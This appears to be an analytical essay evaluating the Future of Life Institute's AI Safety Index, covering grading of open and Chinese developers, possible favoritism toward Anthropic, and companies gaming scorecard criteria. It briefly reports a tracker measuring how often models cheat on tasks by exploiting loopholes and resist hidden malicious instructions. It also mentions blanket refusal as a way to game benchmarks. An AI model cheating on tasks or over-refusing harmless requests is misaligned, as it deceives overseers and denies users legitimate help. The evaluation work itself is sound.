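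Surveillance gets somewhat more coverage. It comes up in the privacy and military indicators and in HELM AIR, and one grader praised Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic surveillance.

FLI could reply that a rater may specialize. A restaurant inspector checks the kitchen for rats and ignores what the cooks earn, without implying that wages are unimportant. Regulators and courts already deal with discrimination and working conditions, while few institutions check whether a developer could contain a model that escaped its control. This is a good defense of the indicators but a weaker defense of the name "AI Safety Index", because the inspector doesn't claim to grade restaurants on everything that matters.

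### Open-model developers

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the report's framework doesn't suit the way it develops models. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* explains that Mistral publishes open models, which anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep theirs closed. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and none scored above a D-.

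The objection has some basis in the criteria. Once a company releases a model's weights, users can train the safeguards out of it, and FLI marks the company down for this in its fine-tuning indicator. Several other indicators are designed for developers that still run the model after release. A closed developer can publish the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version, but someone who has downloaded an open model can write a new prompt and keep the old version.

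FLI also credits openness in one place, under user privacy, where it asks whether people can run a company's best model on their own machines, so that their data never reaches the developer. This is one of two checks for that indicator, so if both count equally, a company can gain about 0.9% of the score there for openness and lose 1.9% under fine-tuning. FLI names concentration of power as a harm, but gives no credit for the main political argument for open models, that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

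These rules can't explain Mistral's last place. Moving from an F to an A on fine-tuning would add about 0.07 to its overall score, but it needs another 0.37 to reach a D-. Mistral also had the worst result of the eight tested developers on all four sets of benchmarks. A company with open weights can still do well on these benchmarks, since Z.ai releases the weights of its best model and had the highest score on HELM AIR.

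Most of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to Mistral have nothing to do with whether its models are open. The institute asks the company to publish a safety framework and governance structure, take existential risk seriously and do better on benchmarks. Mistral pledged to develop a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, so at least on that point the institute is holding the company to its own promise. Testing for dangerous abilities before release is arguably more important for an open developer, which can't take a model back after releasing it.

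Mistral could make a stronger case by identifying which indicators don't fit open models and proposing replacements. Max Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

### Chinese developers and Western criteria

Many of FLI's indicators reward companies for publishing policies that no law requires, which is how American developers often regulate themselves. In China, the state sets more of the rules, and companies file their algorithms with regulators and assess the security of their services before release. A Chinese developer may therefore take precautions that never appear in a public policy. FLI accepts that this difference in regulation may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments.

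FLI's answer is a section in the grading sheets that explains the Chinese system, which it carried over from the previous edition. It divides the rules into five types:

- **National laws and regulations** have the most force. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and prison.
- **Local regulations** mostly promote the industry, and a company that ignores them may lose subsidies or access to data.
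- **Technical standards** are voluntary on paper, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules.
- **Drafts** have no legal force, but they give companies early notice of what is coming.
- **Policy guidance** sets the national direction, and companies that follow it find it easier to get government support.

FLI also summarizes the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. It says nobody can be sure whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws that aren't yet in force, and leaves graders to decide.

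Chinese law helps the Chinese companies on watermarking. FLI marks all three as watermarking text because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated content, while it found no text watermark at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. In other domains, FLI criticizes the three for relying on the state. It tells them that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation and not "independent safety leadership".

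The apparent inconsistency comes from what the law covers. According to FLI's summary, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and models that copy themselves, but it isn't in force. A company that leaves labeling to the law is therefore following an existing rule, but there is no such rule yet for catastrophic risk. If the summary is accurate, low marks for risk assessment and existential safety are fair.

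The complaint of Western bias is stronger for Information Sharing. The G7, EU and Seoul indicators there make up 5% of the overall score if graders weight indicators equally. China doesn't belong to the G7 or the EU. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have signed a set of Chinese safety commitments published by a government research institute, but FLI has no indicator for them. Graders see them only as a reference in the sheets on safety frameworks, where one dismissed them as "generic". FLI could fix this by giving credit for any government-backed pledge with comparable duties.

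It is unclear how much the added section changes the grades. FLI doesn't require graders to use it, keeps their marks confidential, and has only one grader who works in China. FLI could find out by asking some graders to mark the Chinese companies without the section and comparing the results.

### When a scorecard says only "safety"

A rater can be fair and competent on one kind of safety and still lack legitimacy as a judge of safety in general. Suppose a researcher who studies biased hiring software reads that Tarn got a B+ for safety. If the scorecard claims only to measure preparation for catastrophe, she can accept the grade as sound, even though it doesn't cover her field. If it claims to measure safety in general, she has a sound reason to reject it, because the rater barely looked at the harm she knows most about.

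The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its website that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". It would be more accurate to say that Mistral publishes no safety framework, did not answer FLI's survey and had the worst benchmark results of the eight developers tested. That description is just as damaging, and Mistral would find it much harder to dismiss.

Journalists shorten the claim further. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that independent experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, then contrasts this with reports that the US military may have used its technology in a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that its model was involved. Krishan presents this as a contradiction, but FLI's experts gave Anthropic a C+ and criticized its military work themselves. Anthropic came first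 partly because it publishes more than its competitors, which doesn't rule out selling to an army.

eWeek describes the Index more carefully as a better guide to how a supplier governs itself than to which product is safest. Even that covers several different questions, so a reader should start with the domain closest to the decision at hand. A school choosing a chatbot would look at Current Harms, and then at the incidents within it, because the benchmarks leave out much of what can go wrong between a child and a chatbot. A legislator drafting rules on catastrophic risk would learn more from Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

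FLI could make this easier by adding a subtitle to the overall grade that describes what it measures, such as "preparation for severe risks, openness and some present harms". It could also let readers set their own domain weights on its website, which would not change the graders' work. Someone who thinks present harms should count for half the score could then see what each company would get.

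## Testing whether grades favor companies close to the safety community

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of FLI's Index. It has unusually close links to the safety community, the network of researchers, funders and nonprofits focused mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of its early investors fund AI safety groups, and one of them, Jaan Tallinn, sits on FLI's board. A reader might suspect that graders from this community give Anthropic good marks because they like the company.

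Nobody prominent appears to have made exactly this accusation against the Index, though Kevin Bass made a similar one in September 2026 against METR, the evaluator that Anthropic had named as an example. The published criticism of the Index is milder. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panelists are researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, and quotes Mistral's complaint that FLI's approach penalizes open models. Neither remark names Anthropic as the beneficiary.

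Anthropic's lead over second place has fallen from 0.58 points in 2024 to 0.38 now. Its four wins are not independent findings, because David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have sat on every panel, and any blind spot they share would have been present each time.

### Four explanations for Anthropic's first place

Anthropic may simply manage risks better than its competitors. If so, it should also do well when outsiders test its models or inspect its internal records.

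It may instead manage risks about as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind but publish more about what it does. If so, its lead should shrink where graders rely less on company documents, and a company that starts publishing more should get better grades even if its conduct stays the same.

Anthropic may instead lead because it shares FLI's priorities. A rater who worries most about catastrophe will look for the work that a company founded on the same worry has chosen to do, so that company can score highest even if no grader is biased. Some organizations reject these priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. The paper is about the wider debate, not the Index, but AlgorithmWatch would probably choose different indicators for a scorecard. If shared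 priorities explain Anthropic's lead, the lead should be largest in the domains about catastrophe.

The last possibility is that graders, out of personal loyalty, give Anthropic a better mark than they would give another company for the same evidence. The direct test is to change the company name on the evidence and see whether the mark changes.

More than one of these can be true, and the first two are especially hard to separate because a company that runs more safety tests also has more to publish.

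### Re-ranking the companies without each domain

If Anthropic ranked first only because of one favorable domain, it would lose the lead without that domain. The table converts the Summer 2026 letter grades to points, leaves out one domain at a time, and averages the other five.

| Domain left out | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
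| Risk Assessment | 2.60 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| Current Harms | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.52 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 0.92 |
| Existential Safety | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 1.26 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2.46 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Information Sharing | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The top four are in the same order in every row. The figures are lower than FLI's published scores because the printed letters are rounded down. The first edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which prints domain scores next to the letters, shows this rounding. For example, Anthropic's 2.67 for Risk Assessment became a C+.

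Rounding in the domain grades can't change the order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when any one domain is dropped. Anthropic's six exact domain scores must add up to about 15.96 (six times 2.66) and OpenAI's to about 13.68, a difference of 2.28. Their widest gap is in Governance, where Anthropic's B covers scores from 3.0 up to 3.3 and OpenAI's C covers scores from 2.0 up to 2.3, so Anthropic leads by less than 1.3. Without Governance, Anthropic would still lead by almost a full point across the other five domains, or nearly 0.2 on average. By the same calculation, OpenAI stays at least 0.17 ahead of Google DeepMind on average, whichever domain is dropped.

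Changing the weights doesn't help Anthropic's competitors much either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic leads in every domain except Risk Assessment, where OpenAI is ahead. Both got a C+ there, so OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4. With the other five domains weighted equally, Risk Assessment would have to make up more than half of the score for OpenAI to come first overall.

The lower half of the table is less stable. Without Current Harms, xAI would rise from seventh to fifth, judging by the rounded letter grades. On Current Harms alone, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both C-) rank above Meta (D-). One grader called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a $375 million jury finding against it. Meta's fourth place therefore depends on how it handles larger risks, and is of little use to a parent choosing a chatbot.

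#### Where does Anthropic's lead come from?

Splitting the domains in half gives a result the shared-priorities explanation doesn't predict. Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety are the domains mostly about catastrophe.

| Domains | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety | 2.10 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| Current Harms, Governance, Information Sharing | 3.00 | 2.23 | 2.13 |

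Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.13 in the first group and 0.77 in the second. If a shared fear of catastrophe were driving the grades, one would expect the larger lead in the first group. Shared views could still explain the lead in a subtler way, because FLI and Anthropic may also agree about what good governance looks like. FLI's previous edition praised Anthropic for supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and someone who thinks the law is a mistake would not count that support in Anthropic's favor.

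A skeptic should look most closely at governance, because it accounts for the largest share of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (1.0 of the 2.7 points across six domain grades) and the evidence for the gap is mixed. Both companies publish their whistleblowing policies, and FLI's staff scored them almost equally for quality. Those are two of the four governance indicators. If graders weighted all four equally, Anthropic would need to beat OpenAI by about two full letters on each of the others, company structure and whistleblowing record, to produce the one-point gap.

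There are good reasons for some of this. Graders thought OpenAI's whistleblowing record did not match its policy, citing its alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. The previous edition noted criticism of OpenAI's new legal structure, a for-profit company with a legal public purpose like Anthropic's, although its reviewers preferred this to a pure for-profit structure. But both indicators require a lot of judgment, so a grader's liking for Anthropic could have the most effect here. Anthropic would still come first without this domain.

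### Does answering the survey raise a company's rank?

In the Summer 2026 edition, the five companies that answered FLI's survey all ranked above the four that did not. If ranks had nothing to do with the survey, this would happen once in 126 times. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies' growing willingness to answer "shows that they care". The earlier editions make this look less convincing.

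The table gives each company's overall score and whether it answered the survey. The Summer 2025 answers come from Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

| Developer | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, no | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32, no | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, no | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
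| Meta | 0.65, no | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11, yes | 0.62, yes | 1.12, yes | 0.88, yes |
| xAI | 0.75, yes | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98, no | 0.87, no |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37, no | 1.02, no | 0.47, no |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33, no |

In 2024, only Zhipu and xAI answered FLI's questions, and they came fourth and fifth out of six. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed FLI to material they had already published. FLI lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage. Zhipu and xAI each got a C in that domain, better than Anthropic's D+, but Anthropic still ranked above both overall. In the summer of 2025, the three companies that answered came second, fourth and sixth out of seven, so there was no relationship between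 answering and rank.

The clean split began in the winter of 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering the survey. The survey didn't put Anthropic first, since Anthropic already ranked first before it answered, and its score then rose by only 0.03. Its Information Sharing grade was A- in both the last edition before it answered and the first edition after.

Google DeepMind gained 0.32 in the same edition. Part of this gain probably came from the survey, because the company used it to describe a whistleblowing policy that it does not publish, and its governance grade rose from a D to a C-. But DeepSeek, which didn't answer the survey, gained 0.65, so scores can also move a lot between editions for other reasons, including changes to the indicators and the panel.

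The split also depends on small margins at the boundary. Z.ai was the lowest-ranked company to answer in both of the last two editions. It beat Meta, which had not answered, by 0.02 in the winter, and Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 in the summer. Under equal weights, the credit for answering can raise a company's overall score by up to about 0.07, so FLI may have produced the perfect split itself by rewarding companies for taking part.

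#### Meta and xAI

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the edition when it first answered the survey, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the edition when it stopped answering. This looks like strong evidence that answering the survey improves a company's ranking.

Meta would have risen to fourth place in the summer even with its winter score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just above it, both fell below 0.9. It was also the only company whose score rose, by 0.22. The survey could partly explain why its Information Sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+, but its grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance also went up. Graders noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership, and the new leaders could explain both the better practices and the decision to answer the survey.

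xAI lost 0.52 points, far more than the credit for answering is worth. Most of its loss came in Governance, where it fell from a D to an F, and Information Sharing, where it fell from a C to a D. Company answers matter most in these two domains, so missing evidence may have cost xAI more than the missing credit did. On the other hand, DeepSeek lost 0.55 without any change in its response to the survey. Graders also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and a company without one would be likely both to skip a 35-question safety survey and to get poor grades.

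#### What else could link the survey to the grades?

A company's resources could affect its grade. Large developers have policy staff who can fill in questionnaires and who write the safety frameworks that FLI grades. In 2024, FLI considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It decided against this for simplicity, and reported that the adjustment would not have changed the ranking.

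Companies also know roughly what they would have to say when they choose whether to answer the survey. A company with a good whistleblowing policy has a reason to describe it, and one without a policy may prefer not to answer. In that case, companies answer because they expect to do well, and answering doesn't itself raise their grades.

Location matters too. The four companies that did not answer this year include two of the three Chinese developers and the only European one. These three may see less benefit in pleasing an American nonprofit.

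FLI could separate these causes fairly easily by publishing two scores for each company, one based on all the evidence and one based only on public evidence. If the two scores were close, the survey would have little effect on the grades. If Google DeepMind's second score were much lower, readers would know how much of its grade depended on answers that nobody outside the company can verify.

Readers can already run a cruder test of disclosure by removing Information Sharing and Governance, the two domains that contain seven of the eight disclosure indicators. Without them, Anthropic scores 2.25, OpenAI 1.98 and Google DeepMind 1.83, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI falls from 0.45 to 0.28. This suggests that openness accounts for some of the lead, but the removed domains also cover company structure and lobbying, and graders in the other four domains still rely heavily on what companies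 publish.

### Looking for loyalty in the marks

The graders' comments on Anthropic have been harsh. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including its reported link to the strike on a school in Iran. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also pursue defense work, but Anthropic was the only company whose military work the graders explicitly weighed. One grader found that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" for its safety evaluations. Others accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving AI, and faulted Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause development.

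Loyal graders would be unlikely to write all of this. But comments hurt a company less than marks do, and Anthropic's mark for Current Harms rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which FLI added the indicators on military use and safety incidents to that domain. The rise may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic had strong benchmark results and the graders' remarks about suicides and harm to children concern OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Still, a skeptic could reasonably ask how much the military work counted against Anthropic, which is impossible to say because the graders' marks are confidential.

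Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade is better evidence against favoritism because the grade itself fell, from a B to a C+. OpenAI took the lead in the domain. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute had noted that Anthropic's latest assessment no longer included a human uplift trial and that the company had begun training on users' conversations by default.

A few graders loyal to Anthropic could in principle have produced its lead of 0.38. If all seven graders marked every domain, two who each marked Anthropic a full letter too high throughout would raise its score by only 0.29, but three could account for the whole lead. If only four people graded each domain, the minimum in the 2024 edition, two would be enough. However, these graders would have had to mark Anthropic a full letter too high in every domain while writing some of the harshest comments in the report.

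The graders' listed careers show no past work at Anthropic either. Across the four panels, only one FLI biography lists past work at a graded company. It belongs to Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher on the 2024 panel who had been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. The biographies do not cover friendships.

Z.ai got a D in the Winter 2025 edition even though its chief executive had just signed the Superintelligence Statement, according to FLI's press release for that edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). This counts against the idea that graders reward FLI's allies, but it doesn't rule out loyalty to Anthropic in particular.

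### Comparing FLI's ranking with other raters'

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have also put Anthropic first, though SaferAI's July 2025 edition had it only narrowly ahead of OpenAI. Two academic projects ranked other companies first. IBM led the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Anthropic came sixth of ten in the index's first edition, in 2023. OpenAI got the highest score in the study of the White House commitments.

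The three raters that put Anthropic first all focus mainly on catastrophic risk. They may rank it first because they share its priorities, or because it really is the best at preparing for catastrophe and unremarkable at other things. Loyalty may also explain the result, since SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both belong to the safety community. The agreement of these two raters with FLI therefore can't settle which explanation is right.

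It is also not independent agreement, because FLI borrows from other raters:

- SaferAI's indicators for Safety Frameworks make up a sixth of the overall score.
- The indicator that starts from AI Lab Watch's list of research is worth 4.2% with equal weights.
- The Stanford center behind the transparency index also produces two of the benchmarks in Current Harms, worth 3.7% together. In 2024, FLI used the transparency index itself as an indicator.

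About a quarter of the score therefore rests on material from these three sources. Anthropic's first place in FLI's ranking doesn't depend on the material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. Dropping both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety removes all of that material, and the order stays the same, with Anthropic at 2.83, OpenAI at 2.25 and Google DeepMind at 2.18.

Tests of how models behave avoid some of these problems, because a company can't improve its result by publishing a policy. Gray Swan's tracker, which iAfrica describes, measured how often models cheat on a task by exploiting a loophole. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's best two models cheated in 4.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's models were the best at resisting hidden malicious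 instructions, with Anthropic's close behind.

Anthropic is thus near the top on both measures but first on neither. This supports the view that the gap between Anthropic and xAI reflects a real difference, but it does not support Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the tracker has its own ties, and OpenAI's win warrants a little caution.

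### Grading without names

FLI gives its graders sheets that name every company and link to the original documents. Removing the names and comparing the blind grades with ordinary ones would directly test whether a company's name affects its grade. Someone outside FLI would need to prepare the blind sheets so that the staff who collected the evidence could not shape it again.

1. Replace company, product and employee names with codes, paraphrase quotations, and remove links.
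2. Randomly assign each grader either the coded sheets or the ordinary ones.
3. Ask the graders who got coded sheets to guess which company each code stands for.
4. Compare each company's average mark in the two groups, looking separately at cases where graders guessed wrong.

If graders gave Anthropic a B for governance on the named sheets and a C+ on the coded ones, loyalty would be a serious explanation for its grade. If the two grades were the same and most graders had failed to identify Anthropic on the coded sheets, the test would rule out loyalty for governance.

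The third step is needed because AI safety experts would immediately recognize many of the companies. There are only nine, and editing can't disguise a widely reported lawsuit. Governance is probably the easiest domain to disguise, since whistleblowing policies resemble each other, and Current Harms would be the hardest. Governance is also where Anthropic's lead most needs checking.

Graders might recognize a company's real documents, so researchers could invent the evidence instead. They might write a plausible plan for testing a future model, tell half the graders that it came from Anthropic and the other half that it came from Meta, and compare the grades. Graders would have to agree beforehand that some of the material might be fictional.

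Seven graders are too few for either experiment. Suppose graders' marks for one company typically differ from the average by about half a point. With four graders in one group and three in the other, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.38, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as Anthropic's whole lead. With 14 in each group, the standard error would be 0.19. FLI would need to recruit more graders, but they could be volunteers who each mark a single domain.

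FLI could do an easier check with the marks it already has. It could recalculate the Summer 2026 scores using only Sharon Li, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, the three graders who have not served on every panel, and report whether Anthropic still comes first. It could also publish the highest and lowest score each company would get after leaving out any one grader. Neither would require FLI to reveal individual marks.

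Blind grading can detect favoritism in how graders score companies, but not in the choice of indicators. If FLI's indicators favor Anthropic, a grader who doesn't know which company she is grading will still rank it first. To test for this, FLI could ask people with other priorities, such as AlgorithmWatch or an association of open-model developers, to write their own indicators for the same nine companies, then have its usual panel grade the companies on them.

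## Spotting companies that optimize for the criteria instead of safety

An impartial rater with sensible indicators can still publish misleading grades, because developers can read the criteria and optimize for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its indicators, grading sheets and survey questions. It keeps most of the indicators from one edition to the next, so a developer that wants a better grade knows almost exactly what the graders will look at.

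### Why measures stop working

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Before anybody graded developers on whistleblowing policies, having one was decent evidence that a company wanted to hear from its staff. Once a policy earns marks, a company that would rather not hear from its staff also has a reason to write one, so having a policy is weaker evidence of the company's attitude.

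Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a school pays teachers a bonus for their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited time, so they will move hours from work that no test measures, such as encouraging curiosity, to work that raises scores. If the unmeasured work is important enough, the school may do better to pay a flat salary. This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours. If doing one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured work can improve both.

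#### Ten units of effort

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has ten units of effort to divide between a safety policy, which the rater scores, and monitoring its own models for dangerous behavior, which the rater can't see. It spends x units on the policy and 10 − x on monitoring. Each extra unit spent on either one helps less than the one before, and monitoring produces twice the benefit for the same effort, so the total safety benefit is √x + 2√(10 − x).

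Before anyone grades the policy, Tarn cares only about this benefit. The benefit is greatest when x is 2, because one more unit would then help equally in either place. Once the rater grades the policy, the good publicity is worth another 3√x to Tarn. Tarn now maximizes 4√x + 2√(10 − x), and the best x is 8.

| | Effort on policy (scored) | Effort on monitoring (unscored) | Policy quality, √x | Safety benefit |
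|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grade | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| After the grade | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

The policy is twice as good, but Tarn is a fifth less safe, even though nobody there has lied or broken a rule. A company can therefore game a scorecard without planning to deceive anyone.

The outcome depends on how much Tarn values the grade. If the publicity were worth only 0.1√x, Tarn would move about a third of a unit. It also depends on whether the grade persuades Tarn to spend more on safety overall. With the same 80:20 split, Tarn would need to spend 15.6 units in total to be as safe as before.

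Outsiders rarely know either of these things about a real company. FLI's Max Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he has an interest in that being true, and the article gives no example.

There is better evidence that developers tend to favor safety work that also benefits them commercially. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found that 39% were about training models with human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass their makers. None covered the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or ways to limit the damage from a model that doesn't do what its developer intends. The pattern is only suggestive,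 since companies keep some research private. It also predates FLI's first Index, so scorecards can't have caused it. But FLI gives credit for published safety research, and a company could earn some of that credit with work it would have done anyway.

### Which indicators are cheap to satisfy?

Five types of indicator are especially easy to satisfy without improving safety. For each type, the table shows how many of FLI's 37 indicators belong to it and what share of the overall score they would make up if graders weighted the indicators within each domain equally.

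| What graders look for | Indicators | Share of score | A cheap way to get credit | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published document | 13 | 40.3% | Write a vague policy | The text doesn't settle what the company must do in a specific case |
| A signature on a pledge | 3 | 5.0% | Sign and change nothing | The promised work doesn't appear by the deadline |
| A completed survey | 1 | 1.7% | Answer the easy questions | Blanks on the hard ones, and claims that nobody outside can check |
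| A score on a known benchmark | 4 | 7.4% | Train on similar questions, or refuse anything that sounds risky | The score falls on new questions, or the model refuses harmless requests |
| An outside review | 2 | 5.6% | Choose a friendly reviewer and a narrow question | The company picked and paid the reviewer, or could edit the findings |

Together these types make up about 60% of the score in FLI's Index. That share is exposed to gaming, but companies have not necessarily gamed all of it. Graders read the documents and can mark a bad one down. The other 14 indicators include a company's record of incidents and its treatment of whistleblowers, which are harder to fake.

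Companies skip the expensive items in the Index. FLI found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it graded, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this pattern if grades matter to companies, but a company that ignored scorecards would probably also do the cheaper things first.

### Safety frameworks without consequences

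A safety framework limits a company only if it specifies which test result triggers which action and gives somebody the power to require that action. The five published frameworks in the Summer 2026 edition are weak on both points. The table summarizes FLI's grading sheets.

| Developer | Domain grade | Danger thresholds | Who decides on a release | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Mostly qualitative | The chief executive, with a senior officer responsible for the framework | A yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
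| OpenAI | C+ | Qualitative, except at the top level for AI research ability | Company leaders, who can reject their safety advisers' recommendation; a board committee can reverse them | Security controls only |
| Google DeepMind | C | Qualitative | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | None |
| Meta | C- | Partly numerical for cyberattacks and loss of control; undisclosed for chemical and biological weapons | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | None |
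| xAI | D | Numerical for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control | Nobody named | None |

xAI's framework is a good example of why a rater should not simply look for numbers. It has quantitative thresholds, which graders want from its competitors, but it doesn't connect them to particular safeguards. It also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. One grader called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

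A reader can test any framework by imagining a bad result and working out from the text what would happen next. Suppose an OpenAI model is found to be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release, its advisers review them, and its leaders decide, though the leaders could overrule the advisers. A reader can't get far with the same test on xAI's framework, because it doesn't say who would decide or what they would have to do.

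FLI's graders seem to have avoided rewarding companies just for having a framework. They judge quality as well as existence, which allowed them to give no framework more than a B-. A yes-or-no scorecard offers less protection against this kind of gaming. In their study of the White House commitments, which counts only what companies publish, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies "themselves control their scores." They considered this fairer than relying on leaks or press reports, because every company can publish if it wants to. However, a company with a good communications department can gain points without changing anything else.

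Whistleblowing policies have a similar weakness. Companies with a policy generally did well on the parts an employee sees first, such as anonymous reporting channels and protection against retaliation. But even the best scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. These companies may have written their policies partly for show, or they may still be building the rest.

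FLI limits the damage by also grading how companies treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but graders marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. They also criticized Google DeepMind over retaliation complaints, and Alibaba Cloud over retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. When a rater grades a company's track record as well as its policy, the company gains less from the policy alone.

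### Pledges that companies break or rewrite

Signing a commitment probably takes less effort than anything else a scorecard can reward. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no safety framework, but FLI reports that they got some credit in that domain for signing commitments. The credit was small, since DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F.

Mistral is the clearest case. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which required companies to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. In June 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence, Mistral was 16 months late. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report, six months after signing, what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done the same without the pledge.

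Pause commitments are harder to judge, because companies can honor them for years without having to do anything. A developer promises to stop developing or releasing models if they become too dangerous for its safeguards, and nobody finds out whether it meant it until a model gets that far. According to FLI, four developers have weakened such promises:

- **Anthropic** replaced its commitment to pause on its own with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. It now separates the safeguards it will adopt alone from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. It may also justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its competitors', although its board and an oversight trust must approve if that comparison plays a major role.
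- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. It must acknowledge this publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the others'. Its framework still lists halting development as a response to the most dangerous capabilities.
- **Google DeepMind** has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, according to one grader.
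- **Meta** has also backslid on its commitments, according to the same assessment.

One defense of these changes is that if a company stops alone, it may hand its lead to a less careful competitor, and the world might be no safer. The graders replied that if every company waits for the others, they will race each other to the bottom. Both arguments are plausible even if the original promise was sincere.

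Dropping a pledge isn't gaming, because it should lower a company's grade. But it shows that any credit the company earned for the pledge was for something it could take back. In Summer 2026, the year's main complaint about the leading companies barely showed in their overall scores. Anthropic's fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, while Meta's rose by 0.22. Improvements elsewhere may have hidden the penalty, and OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, so earlier editions may already have marked it down.

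The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed in 2024, include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the company's own thresholds. If graders give credit for the signature alone, a company can rewrite its own framework and keep its marks for the pledge.

### Surveys, benchmarks and hired reviewers

Answering a survey takes a few days of staff time, and FLI has to trust the answers. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, so a company can learn from the questionnaire what a good policy contains. The evidence is mixed on whether answering improves a company's rank. A useful way to spot gaming is to compare a company's answers with what it tells its employees and customers. An employee can't easily hold a company to a policy that exists only in a questionnaire.

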